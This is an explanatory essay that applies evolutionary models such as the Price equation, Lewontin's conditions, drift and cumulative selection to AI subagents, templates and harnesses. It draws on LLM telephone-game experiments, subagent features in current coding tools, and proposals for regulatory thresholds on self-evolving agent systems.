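Parent i has trait value zᵢ and leaves wᵢ offspring, whose average value is zᵢ′. Divide wᵢ by the average number of offspring to get the parent's relative fitness vᵢ, so that the values of v average 1. Each parent counts in the next generation in proportion to its offspring, which means that the new mean of the trait is the average of vᵢzᵢ′ over all parents. Next, write zᵢ′ as zᵢ + dᵢ, where dᵢ is the change that copying introduces. The new mean is then

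average of vᵢzᵢ + average of vᵢdᵢ.

Subtract the old mean. Because v averages 1, the average of vᵢzᵢ minus the average of zᵢ is just the covariance of v and z. So

change in the mean = Cov(v, z) + E(vd),

where E stands for the average over parents. Cov(v, z) is the selection term, which is positive when parents with high values leave more offspring. E(vd) is the transmission term, the average change in copying, with more weight on the parents that have more offspring.

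An orchestrator might run four subagents with retry settings of 1, 1, 3 and 3, then launch new subagents with settings derived from those of earlier ones.

| Subagent | Retry setting | Offspring | Offspring's setting if copied exactly | Offspring's setting if rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | none | none |
| B | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 3 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| D | 3 | 2 | 3 | 2 |

The parents' mean is 2. With exact copying, the offspring have settings of 1, 3, 3 and 3, and their mean is 2.5. The average number of offspring is 1, so v equals w, and the selection term is (0×1 + 1×1 + 1×3 + 2×3)/4 − 2 = 0.5. The transmission term is zero.

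Suppose that a model rewrites the settings for each new subagent and pulls them halfway toward a default of 1. The selection term is still 0.5, but the transmission term is (0 + 0 − 1 − 2)/4 = −0.75, so the mean falls to 1.75. All three of Lewontin's conditions hold, since the settings differ, the subagents with high settings leave three offspring while the others leave one, and the slope is ½. The mean falls even though selection favors higher settings because of transmission bias, a systematic difference between parents and offspring that arises in the copying.

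Selection still made a difference. If each subagent had left exactly one offspring, the same rewriting would have produced 1, 1, 2 and 2, with a mean of 1.5. The actual mean was 1.75, so one could credit selection with the difference of 0.25 rather than with 0.5. The philosopher Samir Okasha favors this division, in which selection contributes Cov(v, z′), the covariance between a parent's fitness and its offspring's trait, and copying contributes the plain average of d, which is −0.5 in the example. Okasha regards a nonzero Cov(v, z′) as the fundamental requirement for evolution by natural selection, more basic than Lewontin's separate conditions.

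Godfrey-Smith answers with a population in which all the parents have the same setting, but those that leave more offspring happen to have offspring with higher settings. Okasha's covariance is positive there even though the parents don't vary in the trait. Godfrey-Smith also shows that the two accounts differ only in where they put Cov(v, d), a quantity that depends on both fitness and copying. It is −0.25 in the example, and it can be counted under either selection or copying. He concludes that neither version is better in principle, and that seems right. Anyone who reports what share of a change selection caused therefore has to say which version they used.

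The Price equation is also true by arithmetic alone, whatever the reason subagent D left two offspring. Okasha and Otsuka argue in *The Price equation and the causal analysis of evolutionary change* that its terms represent causes only if we add assumptions about the causal structure. An auditor who computes a positive selection term from an orchestrator's logs therefore still doesn't know whether the retry setting helped any subagent succeed.

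### Heritable traits that stay where they are

Transmission bias can exactly cancel selection. *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection* reports an example from the philosopher Robert Brandon, in which twelve individuals are divided equally among three levels of wealth. Two of the richest have two offspring each, two of the poorest have none, and everyone else has one. Half of the parents at the top level and half of those at the middle level have offspring who are one level poorer. The heritability of wealth is 0.74 and richer individuals have more offspring on average, but the next generation again has four members at each level.

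Inheritance can also fail in the individuals that have the most offspring. Godfrey-Smith's example has three short individuals and three tall ones. Five of the six have one offspring each, of the same height as the parent. The remaining tall one has seven offspring, four tall and three short. Across the six parents, the slope of average offspring height on parent height is about 0.86, so height looks highly heritable, but the offspring are six short and six tall, the same proportions as before.

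This could plausibly happen with templates. A company's most successful template is likely to be the one that people copy for many new purposes, and therefore the one they alter most. An engineer who measured heritability across the whole collection, including dozens of templates that nobody uses, would overestimate how well the successful one passes on its traits. The obvious remedy is to weight each parent by its number of offspring. Godfrey-Smith considers this reasonable but points out that heritability then depends on fitness, so the two are no longer separate conditions for natural selection.

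In another of his cases, intermediate individuals are the fittest. Suppose there are two short templates, two medium and two long. One of the short ones leaves a short copy, one of the long ones leaves a long copy, and the medium ones leave four copies between them: two medium, one short and one long. The slope is exactly 1 and medium templates are clearly fitter, but the next generation again has two of each length, because selection draws the population toward the middle while copying spreads it out again.

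### What happens when language models rewrite one another's text

The retry example assumed that rewriting pulls toward a default. Researchers have tested whether language models have such defaults using the telephone game, in which one instance of a model rewrites a text, a fresh instance rewrites the result, and so on.

Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024), in *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, ran chains of 50 rewritings with six models and 20 starting texts, five times for each combination. They gave the models one of three tasks, which were to rephrase the text, to take inspiration from it or to continue it, and measured toxicity (roughly, rudeness), positivity, difficulty and length. For each property they fitted a line,

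final value = I + s × initial value.

The slope s is a kind of heritability over the whole chain. If it lies between −1 and 1, repeating the process leads to the value I/(1 − s), whatever the starting point. Perez and colleagues call this value an attractor and measure its strength as 1 − s. In the retry example, one round of rewriting has I = ½ and s = ½, so the attractor is 1, the default.

Every combination of model, task and property had an attractor in this sense. The attractors were strongest when models continued a text and weakest when they rephrased it, and stronger for toxicity than for the other properties. When models only rephrased, the spread of positivity across the texts stayed close to where it started. So copies keep less of the parent text when the instruction is looser. A slope over 50 copies is also a much harsher test than a slope over one. If each rewriting had a slope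 of 0.99, about 60% of the original differences would remain after 50 rewritings, compared with about 8% at 0.95 and about 0.5% at 0.9.

In a more recent experiment, Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026) found nearly complete convergence. For *Lost Before Translation*, they wrote ten short texts about artificial sweeteners with the same factual content but different degrees of confidence, from very hedged to claims of "biological certainty". They had Gemini 3.0 Flash pass each text along a chain of 100 steps, telling it to share the important parts with the next AI agent, and ran each chain 100 times. The texts' assertiveness scores, on a scale from 0 to 10, initially spanned 4.81 points. After 100 steps they spanned 0.60, the variance had fallen by 98.5%, and all ten texts had converged from both directions to near 4.4.

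The texts still differed slightly according to how they started. The half that started out more assertive averaged 4.54 and the half that started out more hedged averaged 4.29, so the gap between them had shrunk from 3.06 points to 0.25. If the loss were spread evenly over 100 steps, the slope would be about 0.975 per copy, which would be easy to mistake for perfect inheritance in a test of a single copy. The loss was probably uneven, so this is only a rough guide.

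Concrete facts survived better than tone. Ghafouri and Ferrara also sent a 195-word news article about library renovations through the same kind of chain and tracked 26 pieces of information in it. On average 8.8 survived, and most of the losses came in the first 20 steps. The name of the city survived in every chain, while hedges had a half-life of one step. The texts shrank to about 50 words, which suggests that much of the loss came from the instruction to share the important parts, since it encourages summarizing. A model told to preserve every line of a template would presumably lose less. But these experiments suggest that the template's caveats (such as "check the filing date, which is often wrong") would be lost first, which matters if they are what makes the template valuable.

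Random sampling can keep producing new variants, but it may offer only limited protection against repetition. In experiments by Geng and colleagues, models repeatedly rephrased single sentences. With greedy decoding, they soon settled on a fixed sentence or a short cycle. One model alternated between "We begin with a prologue" and "We start with a prologue". With sampling, at least 66% of GPT-4o-mini's chains still produced new sentences between steps 451 and 500, but each chain also kept returning to a small core of sentences. *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models* (2025) also found repeating cycles across several models and text lengths, and changing the prompt or model disturbed them only slightly.

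New wording doesn't imply new traits, however. Ghafouri and Ferrara ran their model at a temperature of 1, which let the wording vary, but the level of confidence still converged. Perez and colleagues found that a higher temperature made attractors stronger in the two more constrained tasks. Sampling therefore produces plenty of variation, but it doesn't seem to help a lineage keep a trait that differs from the model's default.

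Rewriting can also improve a text when the writer has learned something. Liu (2026), in *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood*, built 56 small interactive worlds with hidden rules. In each world, a chain of eight agents played one life each, and each agent left the next a note of at most 300 characters. For comparison, a single agent played eight lives and kept its whole history. All six models tested learned something in the chain, but less than they did alone. The eighth agent did about as well as the single agent had after four lives.

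Each note in this experiment had exactly one successor, so no note was fitter than another and the selection term in the Price equation was zero. All the progress came from agents adding what they had learned to what they had inherited. This is the kind of acquired change Gabora had in mind, which accumulates without selection.

Most of the loss in the chain came from writing each note from the previous one. When Liu let the writers read the full record of earlier lives but still limited notes to 300 characters, the chain recovered 70% to 82% of the loss in the worlds where the loss was largest. For one model, the share of a world's rules stated in the notes rose from 24% to 47%. Telling the writers to record their evidence or keep a structured ledger changed little. A system can therefore reduce transmission bias considerably by returning to the full record, but this also weakens the line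 of descent, because each note depends less on the one before.

### Selection against the pull of the default

None of these telephone chains involved selection, so they leave open whether selection could keep a trait away from the default. Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution*, tested something close to this by retraining models on text that earlier models had written. They cite Thomas Griffiths and Michael Kalish, who proved in 2007 that if each learner in a chain learns from the previous learner's output and reasons by Bayes' rule, the chain eventually loses whatever the first learner knew and converges on the learners' prior, meaning what they expected before seeing any data.

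In each of ten generations, Guo and colleagues had the current model write 50,000 passages, then trained a fresh copy of the same base model on them. They measured how systematically sentences with similar meanings had similar structures. Without a filter, this score rose to 0.47 by the third generation and then fell to 0.31 by the tenth. In a second version, they discarded a random 30% of the passages in every generation, and in a third, the 30% that scored worst on tests of whether a reader could recover the content. Only the quality filter sustained the structure. Random discarding also shrinks the population, but it doesn't tend to favor well-structured passages, so its selection term averages zero.

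Selection that opposes a default needs a steady supply of variation. In the retry example, where rewriting pulls every setting halfway to 1, the mean can stay at 2 only if the two subagents with a setting of 3 leave all the offspring. Those offspring all have a setting of 2, so selection has no differences to act on, and the next rewriting moves them all to 1.5. Guo and colleagues avoided this because each generation's 50,000 new passages differed in quality.

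## Differential survival and differential reproduction

In each generation, Guo and colleagues discarded the worst 30% of the passages and trained a new model, which wrote 50,000 more. Without that training, the filter would only have made the collection smaller. An AI system can easily end up with only the filter, because deleting a file takes less work than writing a good new version. Filtering alone could be natural selection only under Lewontin's 1970 wording, because his other wordings don't count survival.

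### Deaths without births

The simplest case in Godfrey-Smith's *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection* is culling. A population has two types, A and B, and neither reproduces. B individuals die faster because they are worse at fighting off disease, so A's share rises. Suppose the research system has 40 long-running subagents, 20 that check their sources and 20 that don't. Over a day, the orchestrator ends 5 that check and 15 that don't, and launches no replacements. The share that check their sources rises from half to three quarters.

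Biologists often define evolution as change in gene frequencies, and culling alone changes those. The usual reply is that the definition means change from one generation to the next, so culling doesn't count until the survivors reproduce. Godfrey-Smith points out that this reply assumes all individuals reproduce at the same time, as annual plants do. When they reproduce at different times, there is no distinct next generation, and it is unclear whose offspring we should wait for. He still mostly rejects counting culling alone as natural selection and treats it as one part of the process. He also sees no point in looking for the smallest part that would count as natural selection.

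If culling alone counted as natural selection, heritability would not be necessary, because a careful subagent that survives stays careful without inheriting anything. But if the orchestrator launches tomorrow's subagents from the same templates in the same numbers, half of them will be careful again, whatever happened to the first 40.

### Two offspring each, at different speeds

Counting offspring also gives the wrong result if it ignores how long individuals take to reproduce. In another of Godfrey-Smith's cases, every individual splits into two of its own type, but A individuals split after one day and B individuals after two. Each individual has exactly two offspring, so the types don't differ in fitness under the 1980 wording, even though A spreads.

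Biologists handle such cases by finding each type's growth factor λ, the number by which it multiplies per day. If l(x) is the chance of reaching age x, and m(x) is the number of offspring at that age, then λ is the solution of

1 = Σ λ⁻ˣ l(x) m(x),

where the sum runs over all ages. Late offspring count for less in a growing population because they join it when it is already larger. For A the equation becomes 1 = 2/λ, so λ is 2. For B it is 1 = 2/λ², so λ is the square root of 2, or about 1.41. Starting from one of each, after ten days there are 1,024 A individuals and 32 B individuals.

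In a system whose parts run at different speeds, fitness has to be measured as a rate of increase on a shared clock, not as copies per individual or per task. Suppose the orchestrator makes two copies of a patent-review template after every 50 successful tasks and retires the original. One template tells subagents to skim abstracts, which takes four minutes per task, and another tells them to read whole filings, which takes an hour. Each template leaves two copies, but the skimming template completes the cycle 15 times as fast. Skimming templates will take over the system unless the orchestrator's test for success detects what skimming misses.

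Limiting the total number of templates doesn't remove this advantage. If the system deletes templates at random, so that the same fraction k of each type survives each day, A is multiplied by 2k per day and B by 1.41k, and A gains on B just as quickly. But in a shrinking population where each template leaves half a successor on average, A is multiplied by 0.5 per day and B by 0.71, so the slower type gains.

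Growth factors also assume that survival and reproduction schedules stay fixed, that the mix of ages has stabilized, and that each individual has one parent. An orchestrator that changes its copying rule every month, or merges two templates into one, breaks these assumptions. Godfrey-Smith's definition of natural selection therefore refers to different rates of reproduction without naming a specific measure. It leaves out differences in survival that never affect reproduction, such as some individuals living longer after their last offspring.

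### Persistence in place of reproduction

Some philosophers think persistence is more basic than reproduction, which is just one way of lasting. Frédéric Bouchard argues that natural selection favors lineages that persist, and that a lineage may consist of a single organism, such as an aspen grove that persists by growing. The biologist W. Ford Doolittle extends the idea to branches of the tree of life and to patterns such as the nitrogen cycle. According to Arthur, the modern cycle has lasted about 2.7 billion years, although the species that carry it out have changed a good deal. A procedure in an AI system could similarly persist through a long succession of subagents.

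Bourrat (2013), in *From survivors to replicators*, uses "survivors" for things that differ in how long they last but never reproduce. His example, from the biologist Leigh Van Valen, is granite. Weathering turns its feldspar and mica into clay but hardly affects its quartz, so many beaches consist largely of quartz grains. Bourrat calls this weak natural selection and contrasts it with paradigmatic natural selection, which can produce an eye.

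He used simulations to find out what the weak kind lacks. In the first, 5,000 survivors each had a fixed chance of living through each time step, drawn at random between 0 and 99%. They all died out. Adding one long-lived individual that produced ten sterile offspring per step only postponed extinction to about step 700. The population recovered once offspring could inherit the ability to reproduce, even though at most 20% of them did.

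But survival still didn't improve much, because every newborn drew its chance of survival at random. The longest-lived type leveled off near 5% of the population. When offspring inherited their parent's chance instead, the longest-lived type soon took over. In later simulations, the reliability of inheritance could also mutate, and it rose nearly to its maximum over roughly 100,000 steps. Bourrat concludes that reproduction and heredity can be products of natural selection and need not come before it. His later populations start with individuals that can already reproduce, though, so he explains how reproduction improves more than how it begins.

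Papale (2020), in *Evolution by means of natural selection without reproduction*, objects that persistence alone can explain which members of a population remain but not how they acquire complicated new traits, because the members die before enough useful changes accumulate. Bouchard's aspen lives long enough to accumulate them only because it grows new trunks, and Papale counts that growth as reproduction of the aspen's parts, as Godfrey-Smith does with the strawberry.

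The argument from extinction is weaker for software. Quartz grains wear away and trunks rot, but a template lasts until something deletes it, and anyone with permission can edit it in the meantime. A single template could in principle accumulate improvements for decades without being copied.

### A spreadsheet in place of parents

Papale thinks complex adaptation needs a population that varies in fitness, maintains its size and has "memory", meaning that its present composition depends on its past composition. He does not want to restore the old requirement of parents and offspring. In 2014 the philosopher Mathieu Charbonneau had argued in *Populations without Reproduction* that processes without lines of descent could serve the same function as reproduction.

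*Defending the Importance of Lineage-Forming Reproduction in Evolution by Natural Selection* (Zhang and Li, 2025) describes Charbonneau's main thought experiment. A researcher makes bacteria that cannot reproduce, exposes them to a toxin and records in a spreadsheet how many of each variant survive. The researcher then synthesizes a new population in the same proportions as the survivors and repeats the procedure. Because the spreadsheet merges the individual results into totals, no bacterium has a parent, yet the most resistant variant eventually dominates.

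An orchestrator can easily make a trait spread among subagents even if no subagent passes anything to another. If 60 of today's 100 successes came from careful subagents, the orchestrator could make 60 of tomorrow's 100 subagents careful.

Zhang and Li deny that the bacteria are a case of paradigmatic natural selection, arguing that synthesizing each generation from scratch cuts its evolutionary link with the last one. They also credit the researcher, comparing the bacteria to a swimmer whose every movement is controlled by people underwater. The comparison seems too strict, since viruses evolve even though they also depend on outside machinery for their copying. Each new bacterium also follows the description of a variant that survived. If a genome assembled in a laboratory belongs to the lineage of the genome it was modeled on, then the variants have lineages even though individual bacteria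 have no parents. In any case, Zhang and Li limit their conclusion to biology.

The more serious limit is that a spreadsheet with a fixed list of variants, like a fixed set of templates, never yields anything better than the best variant already on the list. If a bacterium mutated and the researcher sequenced it and added a row for the new variant, later improvements could build on earlier ones.

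Zhang and Li also find a flaw in Papale's definition of memory, which measures how similar successive states of a population are. If half the population is black and half is white, and each black individual has three black offspring while each white one has one white offspring, the black share rises from 50% to 75%. The two states differ considerably, so memory is low, even though inheritance is perfect and selection is strong. Weighting each parent by its number of offspring before comparing the two generations seems to fix this, because the black share is then 75% in both.

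### Sieves and cumulative selection

Arthur goes further and drops the population as well. He starts with any system that has features, whose values at a given moment make up its state. The system undergoes cumulative selection if

- the values vary randomly over time (variation),
- some states last longer than others (differential persistence), and
- the persistence of the current state is similar to that of recent states (memory).

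A change that makes the state less stable is soon followed by another, while one that makes it more stable lasts longer, so an observer is more likely to find the system in a stable state. The third condition allows improvements to build on one another, because each state starts out about as stable as the one before it. Arthur relaxes the randomness requirement when he counts neural network training as an example.

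A sieve produces no new variation. Arthur describes a cylinder with a stack of meshes, each finer than the one above. Beads of many sizes go in at the top and only the smallest reach the bottom. The result looks like repeated selection for smallness, but no bead changes size, so the meshes only separate beads that were already there. The weathering of granite and the culling of the 40 subagents are also sieves, as is any system that keeps deleting routines without writing new ones, however sophisticated its deletion rule.

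Other processes do not meet Arthur's remaining conditions. A population whose variants all do equally well has no differential persistence, and a random search has no memory because each guess is made without using earlier ones.

Memory in this sense is weaker than heredity. In a model by Joan Roughgarden, animals release all their microbes into a common pool, from which the next generation draws at random. Animals with more helpful microbes have more offspring, but those offspring don't especially resemble them. The average number of microbes per animal still carries over between generations, so Arthur says the population undergoes cumulative selection without meeting Lewontin's third condition. The same would be true of subagents that put all their notes in a shared store and drew from it at random. Papale used Roughgarden's model to argue that natural selection can work without lines of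 descent. Zhang and Li replied that an animal and its microbes are not a proper unit of selection in this case, because a mutation that kills the animal leaves its microbes free to live elsewhere, much as ending a subagent leaves its notes in the store. Arthur agrees with Zhang and Li that the process in the model is not natural selection.

If persistence replaces fitness, a state can last for uninteresting reasons and still count as successful. Arthur defines an adaptation as any feature value that increases persistence. A template that nobody has permission to edit is extremely persistent, so its read-only setting counts as an adaptation, and may be its best one. An engineer who finds an old, unchanged template needs to know whether it outlasted attempts to improve it or whether nobody tried.

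### A phrase in ten minutes

Arthur's main example is a combination lock with 23 wheels, each showing a letter from A to Z. The goal is the phrase METHINKSITISLIKEAWEASEL, which Richard Dawkins used in 1986 for a similar purpose. A random search spins all the wheels every second and needs 26²³ attempts on average, which takes about 10²⁵ years. A cumulative search leaves each correct letter in place, spins only the others, and takes about 10 minutes on average.

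The ten-minute figure is for Arthur's worst case, in which the letters must be found in order from left to right. Each letter takes 26 attempts on average, so 23 letters take about 23 × 26 = 598 seconds. The exact figure is 576 seconds, because a spin sometimes gets several letters in a row. If the letters can be found in any order, the search takes only about a minute and a half, because it covers all the missing letters at once.

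Arthur illustrates the difference with a word puzzle in which a player turns HEAD into TAIL by changing one letter at a time. A player who may use any string can replace the letters in order, but one limited to real words has to find a route such as HEAD, HEAL, TEAL, TELL, TALL, TAIL. Editing a template may be similar when one edit helps only after another has been made, and sometimes no workable path exists.

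Adding more searchers does little to make up for not keeping partial results. A billion random guesses can find a phrase of about 6 letters, and a billion searchers making a billion guesses each can find one of about 12. By the same arithmetic, running 10,000 subagents in parallel instead of one adds fewer than three letters to the length of phrase they can find, if none of them keeps partial results.

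The lock must also keep correct wheels in place. Let ν be the chance per step that it spins a correct wheel again. With 23 wheels and 26 letters, Arthur's formula sets the limit for cumulative selection at ν = 1/(25 × 22), or about 0.2%. This limit is not sharp. In the long run, the whole phrase is in place about a third of the time at 0.2% and about 0.6% of the time at 1%, which is still far better than random guessing. At 10%, the fraction falls to about 3 in 10 trillion.

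None of this requires a second lock, so Arthur seems right that a population isn't necessary for building something improbable out of small random changes. But the mechanism that holds a correct wheel in place has to detect a correct letter, and tests of a template usually return only one score for the whole. Suppose the lock changes one randomly chosen wheel per second, receives only the total number of correct letters, and undoes any change that lowers it. Starting with no correct letters, the process still takes only about 37 minutes on average. To undo a change, however, the system must keep the old version until it has tested the new one, so two versions exist briefly and only one survives.

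According to Arthur, Doolittle and Papale reply that modification is really a form of reproduction. On this view, each state of the lock would be the offspring of the previous state, and the whole search would be ordinary natural selection. Arthur answers that it makes no difference whether someone erases and rewrites one lottery ticket or copies its good numbers onto a new one, and that "one ticket that gets modified" is the plain description.

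Another problem with the reply is that there would still be no differences in reproduction, because every state would have exactly one successor, like the notes in Liu's chains. The lock would become a Darwinian population only if the system kept both the old and the new version and made further versions from each. A single template that an AI system edits, tests and sometimes restores can therefore adapt by cumulative selection, but it does not undergo natural selection in Lewontin's sense until its versions multiply.

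### How fast a favored type spreads

In a population, an improvement can spread to other members. Let p be the favored type's share, and let it leave 1 + s offspring for every one that its rivals leave. Putting these values into the replicator dynamics and subtracting p gives the change in one generation, which Arthur also uses:

Δp = sp(1 − p) / (1 + sp).

Suppose a type leaves 10% more copies than its rivals (s = 0.1). At a share of 1%, it gains about 0.1 percentage points in a generation, because few individuals carry the advantage. At 50% it gains 2.4 points, and at 99% about 0.1 again, because few rivals are left to replace. The ratio of favored individuals to rivals grows by 10% each generation, so going from 1% to 99% takes 97 generations, which is nearly two years if the system makes new templates once a week. A type that leaves twice as many copies as its rivals needs only 14 weeks.

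Arthur uses this formula to show that Lewontin's conditions are a special case of his own. He treats the whole population as the system and its share p as the state. When s is small, the population takes a time of about ε/(sp(1 − p)) to move a short distance ε from p, so persistence depends on fitness. But the expression has the same value at p = 1% as at p = 99%, so a population that has barely begun to adapt is about as persistent as one that has nearly finished. A template's long dominance therefore doesn't show that it is the best one available, because a better rival may still be rare.

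### Luck in small populations

The growth formula describes averages, which are reliable only in large populations. In small populations, a type can spread or vanish by chance, which biologists call drift. Brandon argues that drift can satisfy Lewontin's conditions, and under the 1980 wording it does. Arthur replies that fitness should mean the probability of surviving and reproducing, which is equal for neutral variants whatever happens to them.

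Okasha suggests separating selection from drift by comparing each individual's actual number of offspring with the expected number and attributing the difference to drift. Godfrey-Smith objects that an individual can have the expected number by accident. Suppose the orchestrator normally makes two copies of a template each month because the template finds good sources. This month the template finds none, but a scheduling fault makes the orchestrator copy it twice anyway. The actual number matches the expected one, but not because of the sources the template found. Godfrey-Smith's own definition avoids this problem by requiring a causal link between trait and reproduction. The same requirement also rules out counting a trait as selected for when it only spreads alongside a useful one. If the template that finds the best sources happens to use British spelling, British spelling will spread,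 but not because of selection for spelling.

The standard Moran model, named after the statistician Patrick Moran, shows how much population size matters. At each step, the model picks one individual to reproduce, with a probability proportional to its fitness, and one to die, with an equal chance for everyone. The offspring fills the empty place, so the population stays at N. If a new variant has r times the fitness of the others, it is always r times as likely to gain a place as to lose one. Starting from a single individual, its chance of taking over the whole population is

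(1 − 1/r) / (1 − 1/rᴺ),

or 1/N if r is exactly 1.

| Fitness of the new variant relative to the others | Chance of taking over among 5 | Chance of taking over among 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 16% | practically zero |
| 1 (neutral) | 20% | 0.1% |
| 1.1 | 24% | 9% |
| 2 | 52% | 50% |

Among five subagents that inherit from one another, a variant that starts as a single individual with 10% higher fitness usually disappears, and one with 10% lower fitness takes over nearly one time in six. Selection is present, but it hardly affects which variant takes over. Among 1,000, the fitter variant still disappears about 91% of the time, because the first individual may die early. But it is 91 times as likely to take over as a neutral variant, compared with 1.2 times among five. An auditor who finds that one style has replaced all the others in a group of five has learned very little about whether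 it was better.

Larger populations also produce more new variants. If every individual is equally likely to produce a variant with a 10% advantage, a population of 1,000 produces 200 times as many as a population of five. Each is less likely to take over in the larger population, so the number that succeed per generation is about 76 times as high. Takeovers take longer in larger populations, though Arthur notes that for beneficial variants the time grows only with the logarithm of the population size.

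For natural selection, the size of a population is the number of individuals that can pass on their differences. If a company runs 1,000 subagents but launches them all from five templates, and never updates the templates with what the subagents learn, the population has five members. This is likely to be common, since launching subagents takes far fewer resources than maintaining hundreds of different templates.

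But the orchestrator can leave less to chance than the Moran model does by testing each template many times before deciding which to copy. Suppose one template succeeds at 50% of its tasks and another at 55%. If the orchestrator tries each on 20 tasks, copies the one with more successes and settles ties at random, it picks the better template only about 62% of the time. With 1,000 tasks each, it does so about 99% of the time. A population of five templates can therefore respond quite reliably to selection if its 1,000 subagents serve as repeated trials.

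## Copying subagents

An orchestrator can make new subagents by launching them from a fixed template, copying a running subagent, rewriting a template after a good run, or letting subagents write the templates of their successors. Small differences between these designs determine which of Lewontin's conditions hold.

### How current systems launch, brief and end subagents

In Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, a template is a text file. According to Anthropic's *Create custom subagents*, the file needs a name and a description of when to use the subagent. It can list permitted tools and specify a model, and the rest of the text becomes the subagent's standing instructions. Claude, acting as the orchestrator, compares the task with the descriptions, picks a template and writes a message explaining the job. The subagent starts with that message, its instructions and some general project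 notes, but it doesn't see the conversation so far. When it finishes, only its result goes back to the main conversation. Its transcript stays on disk for 30 days by default, and Claude can resume most subagents where they stopped.

In a June 2025 post quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, Anthropic reported that early agents launched 50 subagents for simple queries and distracted one another with constant updates. Its engineers dealt with this mainly by rewriting prompts. The lead agent now gives each subagent an objective, an output format, advice on tools and sources, and clear limits on its task.

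OpenAI's programming tool Codex works in much the same way. According to OpenAI's *Subagents* in May 2026, Codex launched subagents from template files, waited for all the results, combined them and closed the threads. By default, it kept at most six threads open, and subagents could not launch their own. OpenAI warned that deeper nesting could lead to "repeated fan-out". Codex then launched subagents only when a user explicitly asked. By September, ChatGPT could launch them unasked at its Ultra setting, and Codex could launch them when a project file or stored skill called for it. Stored text can therefore affect how many subagents a system launches.

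### Launching from a fixed template

In the simplest design, the orchestrator launches every subagent from an unchanging template and discards each subagent after use. The subagents vary, but none is the parent of another by the parenthood test, so they satisfy neither heritability nor differential reproduction.

A single optional setting in Claude Code lets subagents pass information to later runs. It gives a template its own memory directory, which its subagents can edit. The first 200 lines of the main notes file, or the first 25 kilobytes if that is shorter, go into the context of every later subagent launched from the template. A later subagent can therefore use a search trick that an earlier one wrote down.

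This still doesn't give Monday's best subagent more offspring than its worst, because all of Monday's subagents write to one file and all of Tuesday's read it. This resembles Roughgarden's common pool of microbes. Individual subagents would differ in fitness only if the system kept their notes separate and started more of Tuesday's subagents from the notes of those that did well.

### Forking a running subagent

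A fork is a copy that starts with its parent's whole conversation. Claude Code allows forks of the main conversation, and Anthropic recommends them for trying several approaches from the same starting point. Forks easily pass the parenthood test, because if the original had read different filings, the fork would have started with those filings in its context. Copies are identical at first but diverge as soon as they receive different instructions or random sampling produces different outputs.

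Differential fitness is missing, however. A fork in Claude Code cannot fork again, so one that works well has no more offspring than one that works badly. For fitness to differ, forks would have to be able to fork, and those that perform better would have to do so more often.

Suppose the research system makes eight forks of a patent subagent and lets them work for half an hour. Three of them start reading each patent's legal claims before its abstract. The orchestrator keeps the two forks that found the most relevant patents, both of which happen to be among those three, and forks each of them four ways. All eight forks in the next generation have a record of reading the claims first, so they will probably keep doing it. The habit has gone from three forks in eight to all eight in one round. The new forks also inherit everything else in their parents' conversations, including any mistakes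 about filing dates.

Such a lineage can't continue indefinitely, because a context has limited room. If it holds 200,000 tokens and each round adds 25,000, it is full after eight rounds. Claude Code then automatically summarizes the older material, so later offspring inherit a rewritten text, with the kinds of loss that occur in the telephone-game experiments. Unless the system saves something, the population disappears when the task ends.

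In Claude Code, a subagent launched by another subagent normally starts from its own template and receives only a message describing its task. The launching subagent could copy its own instructions into that message, but Claude Code has a fixed limit of five levels, which allows only four rounds of reproduction. In four rounds, a type that starts at half the population and leaves 10% more copies than its rivals would reach only 59%, while one that leaves twice as many would reach 94%. A limit on depth therefore restrains weak selection much better than strong selection.

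### Rewriting a template after successful runs

In a third design, the system improves the template based on the runs that succeeded. Anthropic did something similar with the descriptions that tell agents how to use a tool. In the post that Willison quotes, an agent tries a flawed tool dozens of times and then rewrites the tool's description so that later agents avoid the same failures.

A rewritten template usually resembles its predecessor, so heritability can be high. But if the new version overwrites the old one, only one version exists at a time, so differential fitness is missing.

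*Continual Harness* (Karten, 2026) describes a system in which the model's weights stay fixed while its harness, the software around the model, changes. Four parts of the harness can change: the system prompt, the definitions of subagents, a set of skills written as Python routines, and the memory. The orchestrator can edit the last three as it works. A separate model call, the Refiner, periodically rereads the raw record of the run and rewrites all four in place. The run never restarts, so each revision has to work from wherever the previous one left off.

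The Refiner judges from the record which rules the evidence supports and revises the harness to match, without comparing the scores of rival versions. For a test on ARC-AGI-3, a collection of games whose rules the player has to discover, Karten's team also ran the Refiner after every lost game and completed level. They rated confidence in each memory entry from 1, for an untested guess, to 5, for a rule that play had repeatedly confirmed. The ratings were meant to stop weakly supported rules from dominating later decisions. Karten names better auditing of evidence as the next step.

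In earlier tests on Pokémon Red and Emerald, Continual Harness started with no memory or specialized tools and reached the early and middle milestones about as efficiently as a hand-built harness. On the 25 public ARC-AGI-3 games, it scored 20.54% for a total of $774. Hermes, a harness that can also save skills, used the same Gemini model and scored 8.25% for $5,674. Saved skills produced 62% of Continual Harness's actions. Hermes spent 86% of its 18,717 tool calls running code and only 0.07% saving skills or memories, so it kept rewriting programs it had already written.

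Some of these differences come from the rules of the comparison. On the levels it completed, Continual Harness averaged 1.48 times as many actions as the human baseline, against 15.30 times for Hermes. But Karten's team stopped a Continual Harness game once any level took more than five times the human baseline, while Hermes could take up to 10,000 actions. Only Hermes could complete a level very slowly, which also helps explain why it completed more levels (70 against 64) and cost more. The gap in scores is harder to explain this way, since a slow completion presumably doesn't lower the score. Still, each game ran only once, and the comparison didn't test Continual Harness without the Refiner or saved skills, which Karten credits with most of the gain.

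Under Lewontin's conditions, Continual Harness as a whole counts as a single lineage, like Liu's chains of notes, and it can improve a great deal without any selection among harnesses. It does hold several subagent definitions at once, and the orchestrator could model a new definition on an old one and keep both. Selection among definitions would then be possible, but the design doesn't depend on it.

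Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, nevertheless use Continual Harness to illustrate why regulators should check agent systems for a "functional evolutionary loop". They list five properties to assess:

- autonomous replication or the creation of new instances
- heritable persistence of prompts, memories, tools, code or policies
- ways of producing variation, such as rewriting or fine-tuning
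- selection pressures, from rewards or market performance for example
- access to the outside environment, such as web browsers or cloud computers

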